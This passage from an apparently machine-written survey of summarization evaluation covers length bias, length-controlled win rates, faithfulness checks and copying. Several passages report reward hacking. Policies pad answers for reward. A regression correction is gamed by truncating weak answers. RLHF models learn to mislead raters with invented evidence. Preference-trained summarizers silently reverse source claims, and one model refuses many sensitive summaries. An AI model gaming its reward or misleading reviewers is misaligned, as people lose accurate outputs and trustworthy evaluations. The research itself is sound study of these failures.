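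### Human ratings of longer summaries

Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people rated summaries of 60 news articles from 1 to 7. Across six systems, the average rating for informativeness correlated at 0.96 with average summary length. The researchers had added a question about how efficiently a summary conveyed the main point, expecting it to favour shorter summaries. Those ratings also rose with length, but the correlation of 0.73 was not statistically significant with only six systems.

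They then showed raters the opening sentences of articles, cut off at different word limits. The average informativeness rating was 4.13 with a 50-word limit and 5.22 with a 110-word limit. The longer version contains every sentence of the shorter one, so it can't capture fewer of the article's key points, and I would not call the increase a bias. The raters answered the question correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the system with the higher rating is better at choosing content.

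When the researchers divided each system's informativeness rating by the rating of opening sentences of the same length, the systems' ranking changed. Lead-3 had the highest raw rating, 3.36, and a system meant to show the best that copying can achieve had the lowest, 2.96. That system's summaries averaged only 31 words, and it ranked first after the division.

The ratings Liu and colleagues later collected for CNN/Daily Mail summaries also rose strongly with length, whether or not workers were shown the article. A reward model trained on such ratings would likely learn to associate length with quality.

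### Length in the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues

Stiennon and colleagues allowed only a narrow range of summary lengths, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the references because labelers preferred them. The researchers estimate that length explained about a third of the gap in measured quality between their 6.7-billion-parameter policy and the imitation-trained model of the same size.

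Limiting summary length made length a less useful clue to which summary labelers preferred. On Reddit posts, choosing the longer summary matched the labeler's preference 56.9 per cent of the time, far below the larger reward model's 69.7 per cent. On CNN/Daily Mail, where lengths varied more, it matched 62.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the reward model and only 55.2 per cent for ROUGE.

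None of this shows that the reward model overvalued length, since it may have learned what labelers wanted. Another test comes closer to showing this. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers checked how often the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time and the larger reward model 62.6 per cent. A breakdown in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, 76.2 and 66.0 per cent. It also shows almost no gap when the edit lengthened the summary, with people preferring the edited version 88.6 per cent of the time and the model 89.2 per cent.

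People judged the same edits, so the comparison is good evidence of length bias in the reward model. If the shorter versions had just lost content, people would have rejected them as often as the model did. The reward model had learned a preference for length from the labelers and applied it more strongly than they did.

### How much of the gain from training was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from training on a learned reward comes from longer answers. They used three preference datasets: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply (RLCD). For each, they trained a reward model and then a 7-billion-parameter policy.

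They sorted the answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each group. This separates better answers of the same length from a general move to longer ones:

share not due to length = average reward gain within length groups ÷ total reward gain

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups of answers of similar length. That estimate is rough because the answers from before and after training had few lengths in common. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not due to length rose from 2 to 15 per cent. This share was highest on Stack, perhaps because the answers there were already close to the maximum length.

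Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length. Language models prompted to imitate human raters compared each policy's answers with those of the model before training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
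| Average tokens after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 answers without training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The last row suggests that the judges' preference for long answers probably doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of the time.

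Training for length must therefore have changed more than the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the policy had to reach the target by writing fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, answers grew longer still but won only 53 per cent of the time on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. The experiment shows that the learned reward added little to what a length target could achieve, though the longer answers may still have been better.

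The preference data only slightly favoured longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 60 per cent on Stack and 63 per cent on RLCD. But among answers to the same question, the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the model learned. Its predictions remained uncertain for most comparisons, and those it learned to predict with confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. It then favoured longer answers elsewhere too, so most of its confident mistakes came where the shorter answer was better.

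The same growth appears in more recent training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the open model Qwen3 with a reward model for chat. They used GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version's answers grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

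The 4-billion-parameter version's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard, which was scored without a correction for length, but fell from 40.1 to 33.9 on AlpacaEval, which was scored with one. Its AlpacaEval answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. The two benchmarks use different questions, so length may not explain the whole difference, but a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed the decline.

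### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval has a language model compare a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, and reports how often the system wins. This win rate was easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the prompt given to the baseline model, a version of GPT-4. Its win rate was 22.9 per cent when they asked for concise answers and 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

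To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

probability of winning = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

Here σ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models. The model term reflects the system's general strength, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The fitted number φ measures how strongly the judge's choices correlate with length. The tanh function levels off, so once a response is longer, additional length has less and less effect.

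The last step is to set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose φ is 0.6, an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other terms are zero. The regression predicts a win 61 per cent of the time with the length term and 50 per cent without it.

The correction narrowed the range for the reworded prompts from 22.9–64.3 per cent to 41.9–51.6 per cent. It also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena users may also like long answers, but if removing the effect of length brings the judge's rankings closer to theirs, the judge probably gave length more weight than they did, as the reward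 model of Stiennon and colleagues did.

Those researchers had used nearly the same method in 2020. Their regression predicted labelers' choices from which policies wrote the two summaries and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set the log ratio to zero to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. They applied a similar correction to lead-3 on CNN/Daily Mail, which labelers had rated 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54 for the references. At the references' length, lead-3's predicted rating was 5.68, so length accounted for about four-fifths of its advantage.

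Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the difference in length, much as Sun and colleagues divided F1 by a random system's score. The other averages the win rate over cases where the system's answer is longer and cases where it is shorter. They raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.96 and 0.95 respectively, less than the regression did.

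Correcting for length can create a new way to game the metric. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters and left unchanged the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the system would do well at full length. The system's ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9 per cent. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the latter to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

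### Balanced data and length terms

A length-controlled win rate corrects an evaluation after the fact, but to stop a policy from growing wordy, developers have to change the reward. One way is to balance the reward model's training data. If the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it is 20 tokens shorter, Singhal and colleagues discard some of the pairs with the longer preferred answer until the numbers match. Length then no longer predicts which answer people preferred. DUC's fixed limit and the 24-to-48-token range of Stiennon and colleagues had the same aim, but they reduced the differences in length, which balancing leaves in the data.

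Balancing worked well on one of the three datasets. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any training, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, apparently because it had learned little except length. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting policy was worse than the ordinary one.

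The other approach leaves the reward model alone and adds a length term to the reward. In its simplest form, the policy learns to raise

reward − λ × length

where λ is the price of a token. Summarization had a related idea in the precision part of F1, which charges for every word that fails to match. A price per token charges for useful words as well. When Singhal and colleagues added a penalty of this general kind, training failed on two collections. On RLCD, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's only 44 per cent of the time.

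Li and colleagues explain that subtracting a length penalty from the reward can go wrong because the policy can raise the total by writing less, whether or not the answer is good. Suppose a good answer of 1,000 tokens has a reward of 0.9, a bad one of 100 tokens has a reward of 0.1, and the penalty is 0.001 per token. After the penalty, the good answer has −0.1 and the bad one 0, so training favours the bad one. A smaller penalty would prevent this in the example, but in their experiments every penalty they tried led to rapid shortening and worse performance.

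Their alternative multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

new reward = reward ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group)

With α at 0.33 and an average of 550 tokens, the good answer now gets 0.56 and the bad one 0.09. Being short helps good answers more and adds almost nothing to an answer whose reward is near zero. Comparing an answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt also avoids a fixed length target, so answers to hard questions can be longer. Sun and colleagues used a random system of equal length instead of a reference length for a similar reason.

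The chat experiments used a much smaller α, 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length loses only about 0.13 per cent more of its reward than one of average length. This small penalty can still have an effect because GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread within the group, which magnifies small differences between answers of nearly equal quality.

| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score, length-controlled | Average tokens |
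|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Training with the length factor | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Most of the extra length was therefore unnecessary for these scores. However, the judges in both benchmarks were language models. A length factor also affects only length, so the policy can still exploit other faults in the reward.

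### Whether length is part of quality

Critics object that these corrections discount real content. They argue that a thorough answer is longer because it contains more, so estimating how it would do at the length of a less thorough one removes part of what made it good. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate, and Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people want to compare answers as if they were equally long.

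In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) divide what a judge rewards into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, while information mass is the amount of information, which does. Their correction, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They tested it on three sets of GPT-4 answers, using both human raters and a GPT-4 judge. The table shows how often each set won.

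| GPT-4's answers | People, usual reference | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled | People, reference of similar length | Judge, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Improved in quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled figure is meant to predict people's preferences at equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with their choices when the lengths were similar. On that comparison, it was nearly right for detailed answers and somewhat too generous to concise ones. The uncorrected judge came closer than the length-controlled one to people's ordinary preferences in all three rows, which seems to support the critics, but those preferences were not limited to answers of similar length.

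The length-controlled win rate was clearly wrong for the improved answers. It was 49.4 per cent, which would mean they had no advantage, yet people still preferred them 58.9 per cent of the time against references of similar length. When better answers are also longer, a regression has little basis for separating the effects of quality and length, and here it attributed too much to length. Comparing answers with references of similar length avoids this problem. It requires references of several lengths, which NIST found too expensive when people had to write them, but a language model can produce them cheaply.

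The same figures are also evidence against treating length as quality. People's preference for the improved answers fell from 66.7 to 58.9 per cent when the references were about as long as those answers, so roughly half of their margin over 50 per cent had come from length. This estimate is approximate because the references changed between the two tests.

Some of that half may have been useful information. Whether it was worth reading depends on how valuable the reader's time is, which a rater paid to compare two answers has little reason to consider. The SUMMAC analysts, by contrast, had a task to finish. Longer summaries helped them judge relevance but saved them no time when they sorted documents into categories. The value of extra length therefore depended on the task, even for the same kind of reader, and a correction based only on word count can't account for that.

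## Fluent summaries that are unfaithful to the source

A longer summary has more room for facts that its source doesn't contain. A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it, whether or not those statements are true. Suppose an article reports that a storm closed an airport for six hours, and a summary adds that the airport is the country's second largest. Even if this is true, the summary is unfaithful because the article doesn't support it. If the article gets the number of stranded passengers wrong, a summary that repeats the mistake can still be faithful.

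Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call any unsupported part of a summary a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, for example by giving one person another person's job. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside it. In one of their examples, a system summarizing an article about the race for mayor of London gave the year of the election, 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. (The same summary got the candidate's name and party wrong.)

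Maynez and colleagues would allow additions that are true, because people also draw on background knowledge when they summarize. One reason for a stricter rule is practical, since checking faithfulness requires only the source, while checking truth may require searching well beyond it.

### Why neural summarizers exposed the problem

Extractive systems rarely made such errors because they copied whole sentences. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences overlap less with the source. But copying does not guarantee faithfulness (*Extractive is not Faithful*, 2022). If a summary copies "He denied the charge" but leaves out the sentence before it, "he" can appear to refer to the wrong man.

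A neural abstractive system writes one word at a time, and training makes the words of the reference summaries more probable. Training does not compare the system's statements with the article. If the reference has "400 passengers", "4,000 passengers" counts as one wrong word, much as "400 travellers" would. Researchers noticed these errors early. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) reports that giving a headline-writing system facts extracted from the source sentence, along with the sentence itself, reduced "fake summaries" by 80 per cent.

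Maynez and colleagues measured unfaithfulness on 500 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Three trained annotators read each article alongside its reference summary and the summaries from four neural systems, and marked every unsupported passage. They had strict instructions to ignore all other aspects of quality. A summary counted as hallucinated only if it contained at least one word that all three had marked.

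| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 30.0 | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 30.9 | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer | 32.3 | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer starting from BERT | 38.4 | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| References | – | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The references have nearly as many hallucinations as the systems' summaries because they are the articles' opening sentences, so the totals reflect this collection as much as the neural summarizers. But intrinsic errors were more than twice as common in the systems' summaries as in the references, so the references can't account for all of them.

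Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated summaries were still true. For the BERT-based system, all three annotators agreed that the summary was true in only about one in nine cases, and the rate was lower for the other systems. Most of the additions were not useful background knowledge.

ROUGE scores did little to reveal unfaithful summaries. The pointer-generator's summary of the London article begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The article is about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative who had just won his party's nomination. The summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above the system's average of 30.0.

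| Score | Spearman correlation with faithfulness | Spearman correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The system with the highest average ROUGE score was also the most faithful, so comparing whole systems would have overstated how well ROUGE predicted the faithfulness of individual summaries.

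### Checking a summary by entailment or by questions

The last two rows of the table stand for the two main families of automatic faithfulness checks. Both are reference-free, since they compare the summary with its source. Consider this pair:

- Source: A storm closed the airport for six hours on Tuesday. The closure stranded 400 passengers.
- Summary: A storm closed the airport for six hours. It stranded 4,000 passengers.

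An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. FactCC does this for an article and a summary sentence. Its developers trained it on sentences that a program had altered, for instance by swapping a name or a number, so "4,000" is the kind of error it learned to detect. DAE divides the sentence into grammatical links between words and checks each one. The link between "stranded" and "passengers" should pass and the one between "4,000" and "passengers" should fail, which shows where the error is.

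SummaC compares every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. With illustrative probabilities, the result might look like this:

| | "A storm closed the airport for six hours." | "It stranded 4,000 passengers." |
|---|---|---|
| First source sentence | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Second source sentence | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The simplest version of SummaC averages the highest values to score the summary, which gives 0.52 here. A drawback of averaging is that one false sentence among ten true ones would hardly lower the score.

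QAGS uses one model to generate questions from the summary and another to answer them, once from the summary and once from the source.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|
| What closed the airport? | a storm | a storm |
| How long did the closure last? | six hours | six hours |
| How many passengers did it strand? | 4,000 | 400 |

Two of the three answers agree, so the score is 0.67. QuestEval also generates questions from the source, such as "On which day did the storm close the airport?" The summary doesn't include the day, so its score drops for missing content rather than for an error. Scialom and colleagues' earlier reward used only questions generated from the source, so it measured a summary's coverage but not its faithfulness.

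A question-based check can miss an error when the question repeats it. If a summary invents "the worst storm in a decade", the generated question may be what the worst storm in a decade closed, and the answer from both texts will be "the airport". Maynez and colleagues found cases like this. One false summary blamed the collapse of a coal mine on "the loss of a coal mine", but the generated question was only what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was coal in both the summary and the article. Such cases help explain the correlation of 0.04, though the researchers had built their own version of the check, and others have since done better.

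Entailment scores helped choose between summaries. When Maynez and colleagues kept the summary with the highest entailment probability from the four systems, 31.5 per cent were faithful, compared with 26.9 per cent for the best single system, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They warned that a summarizer could easily score well on entailment just by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

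Their annotations became a standard test called XSumFaith. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on frontier language models, still includes 1,250 items from it. The report explains that word overlap is a weaker clue on XSumFaith than on CNN/Daily Mail, where a check can do fairly well by detecting copied text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both trained detectors and LLM judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, current models could usually spot a wrong name or other entity but were much less reliable at spotting false relations and whole unsupported sentences. They also did worse on summaries of dialogue than on answers to questions.

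### What human preferences leave out

A reward model trained on preferences learns to reward faithfulness only as far as raters' choices depend on it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this dependence in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group checked each text for ten types of error, including factual errors and "inconsistency", meaning misrepresentation of the material in the request.

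The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects. This is partly reasonable, since a refusal is useless to someone who wanted a summary. But the people who gave the overall ratings weren't the ones looking for errors, and any errors they didn't notice couldn't lower their ratings.

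In a further experiment on which errors people notice, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowd workers' error counts with their own careful annotations of 300 texts for each type of error. Crowd workers missed factual errors and inconsistencies in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. The researchers' own annotations are not an independent standard, and assertive texts may have been better in other ways. Still, if assertive writing both raises ratings and hides errors, training a policy on those ratings rewards it for sounding more certain than its source.

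For the main task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose one of two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. People with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers used two learned rewards, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They also trained a programming model with a reward for passing two simple tests.

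| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Before training, bad arguments often contradicted themselves, defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics and quotations. The fault was in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself, because when the researchers rewarded actual correctness, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

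This is a worse failure than the "pls halp" summaries that Stiennon and colleagues got when they optimized their reward too far, because labelers could see that those summaries were bad. Here the human ratings rose along with the reward, so a developer who relied on them to decide when to stop optimizing would have kept going.

However, the task was very hard to judge. Even before training, people were wrong on more than 40 per cent of the passage questions, where guessing would have been wrong half the time. Human feedback has a better record on summaries of short texts, which are easier to check. Stiennon and colleagues also had labelers grade summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The policies trained on feedback scored higher than imitation-trained models on all three, with the largest gain in coverage. Some early gains in accuracy from human feedback came from copying the source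 text, but these policies mostly paraphrased it.

Automatic checks neither confirm nor contradict the gain in accuracy. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues applied an entailment classifier to the Reddit summaries published by Stiennon and colleagues, whose model was trained on human feedback. It classed 94.6 per cent of them as supported by the source, compared with 94.1 per cent for Roit and colleagues' own imitation-trained model. The human-feedback summaries did no worse even though they were about a third longer and so had more opportunities for error.

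The two sets of results are compatible if preferences reward accuracy only when raters can check it. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had a Reddit post and a summary of a sentence or two, while Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for a text the length of a magazine article. Long reports and books are closer to the second case.

### Rewarding entailment directly

If raters overlook errors, a developer can add a faithfulness check to the reward. The idea is older than modern reward models. The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* describes a 2018 headline system that used an entailment score as its reward. Maynez and colleagues complained that early studies of such rewards had not tested whether the summaries became more faithful.

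Roit and colleagues did test this, on XSum. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter model to imitate the references, then trained it further to raise

(1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

P(entailment) is the classifier's probability that the article supports the summary. Its logarithm is −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and −2.3 for a probability of 0.1, so unsupported summaries get a lower reward. The other term is the KL penalty described earlier. One version used a weak penalty (α = 0.1), and the other used a stronger one (α = 0.2) with less random sampling. Three people then answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries and were told to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

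| Summaries | Supported, by classifier | Supported, by people | Salient | Concise | ROUGE-1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Imitation, unsupported references removed | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, strong KL penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak KL penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

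With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that people judged to be supported doubled, rising by 29 points. The classifier's figure was much too high, but it rose by a similar amount, 31 points. ROUGE-1 fell, which is not a concern here because people judged only 23.6 per cent of the references to be supported.

The summaries lost detail, however. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between successive summaries of the same article during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the newer summary had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one. For example, a summary that said two astronauts had "landed in Florida" later said they had "returned to Earth". Raters still found the shorter summaries more salient, probably because many of the missing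 details had been wrong. But a reward for entailment alone doesn't increase when a summary includes a correct detail, and including one always carries some risk.

The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, wrote summaries half as long as the references. Under the same settings, the length of the larger models' summaries changed only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that the larger starting models gave low probability to uninformative summaries, which made the KL penalty better at preventing them.

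Training also could not remove errors that the classifier missed. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names, numbers and job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that in such cases the classifier relied on facts it had learned elsewhere rather than on the article.

### Hallucination rates in current models

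The most widely cited figures come from Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector. It gives models a set of articles, tells them to summarize using only the information provided, and reports the percentage of summaries, excluding refusals, that its detector scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The current test set has more than 7,700 texts, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance.

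When Vectara introduced this set, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3 per cent. Several much more capable models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 1.8 to 5.4 per cent for the best 15 models, most of which are small or mid-sized. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), which draws on later Vectara data, lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 8.3 per cent.

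CodingFleet blames long chains of reasoning, which give a model more chances to drift from the source. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a hallucination rate of 11.3 per cent, about twice the 5.3 per cent of its V3.2. Another possible reason is that Vectara's rules forbid inference and outside knowledge, so even a true addition counts as a hallucination, and stronger models have more knowledge to add.

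The rates depend heavily on the test. The table compares Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025), which used an older and easier set of articles, with the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which used an LLM judge and included tasks other than summarization.

| Model | Vectara, April 2025 | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 6.7% |
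| GPT-4.5 preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |

Measured hallucination rates for the same model can differ tenfold, so no single figure can be treated as the model's rate. The figures are more useful for comparing models on one test, though the ranking can still change with the judge.

These tests look for unsupported statements, but a summary can also mislead by dropping a qualification. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the scientific texts they summarized. A summary might extend a result about some patients to patients in general, restate a past-tense finding in the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

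Broad conclusions of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across the study, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, while Claude models overgeneralized least. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

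The criteria are strict. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as making a broader claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The comparison between models and experts is more informative because the same criteria applied to both. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Preference training may be a cause, because a conclusion sounds more assertive without qualifications, but the study compared finished products that differed in many other ways.

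Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, compared the same models at successive stages of training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other. An LLM judge then checked whether each summary reported the claim as written. The judge allowed a separate disclaimer but not a silent change to the claim.

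After imitation training, Tulu 3 70B, an open model, was only 4.2 percentage points less faithful to the contradicting documents than to the agreeing ones. After preference training with DPO, a direct alignment method, the gap grew to 31.2 points. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9 to 36.3 per cent, and 46.9 per cent of the summaries stated the opposite of the source without any warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar overall gap, 32.3 points, but it refused to summarize 46.6 per cent of the sensitive documents and reversed the claim in only 1.3 per cent.

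When a summary corrects a dangerous falsehood in its source, a reader who asked what the document claims, perhaps to rebut it, gets the wrong answer and has no reason to check, though many readers would prefer the correction. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit from preference data that mark faithful summaries of harmful documents as the worse choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap when they removed the safety examples from the training data.

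## Copying from the source as a substitute for quality

A summarizer can avoid most unsupported statements by copying sentences from the source. Copying also tends to raise ROUGE scores and has often raised human ratings. A policy can therefore improve on all three measures without learning to put the main points of a text in its own words.

### Coverage and density

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced two measures of copying together with a collection of 1.3 million news summaries. Their procedure reads a summary from left to right. At each word, it finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the source, marks the run as a copied fragment, and continues after it. A word that appears nowhere in the source counts as new. Then:

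coverage = sum of the fragment lengths ÷ words in the summary

density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ words in the summary

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to copied fragments. It is unrelated to the DUC measure of the same name. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero.

Take a source of two sentences: "A storm closed the airport for six hours on Tuesday. The closure stranded 400 passengers." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, four possible summaries score as follows:

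| Summary | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm closed the airport for six hours. | 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| On Tuesday a storm closed the airport and stranded 400 passengers. | 2, 5, 3 | 0.91 | 3.45 |
| 400 passengers closed the airport. | 2, 3 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| Bad weather left hundreds unable to fly. | none | 0 | 0 |

The third summary is false even though every word comes from the source, and the fourth is fair even though none does. High coverage is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. High density is better evidence, because a long passage usually keeps its meaning when copied whole. But density also depends on length, since a summary copied as one unbroken passage has a density equal to its word count.

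### Why copied text scores well

Copying raises ROUGE because the people who write references borrow from the source too. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues (2018) found that only 14 per cent of single words in CNN/Daily Mail references are missing from the article, compared with 50 per cent of two-word phrases and 80 per cent of four-word phrases. The writers took most of their vocabulary from the article and rearranged it, so a system that copies the right sentences will match many of the reference's words and a fair number of its word pairs. Even so, Grusky and colleagues found higher coverage and density in these references than in those from DUC, the *New York Times* collection or any publisher in their own data.

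Neural systems copied far more than the reference writers did. See and colleagues' pointer-generator, which can generate a word or copy one from the article, produced summaries in which fewer than 10 per cent of four-word phrases were new. Training on ROUGE increased copying. When Kryściński and colleagues trained their full model with ROUGE-L as a reward, the share of new four-word phrases fell from 34 to 26 per cent.

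They then added a second reward for three-word phrases that don't occur in the article, weighted 0.1 against 0.9 for ROUGE-L. To stop the policy from earning this reward with very short summaries, they multiplied it by the summary's length relative to the reference. The share of new four-word phrases rose to 47 per cent, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 41.1 to 40.7. Raters found the summaries about as relevant as the pointer-generator's but slightly less readable.

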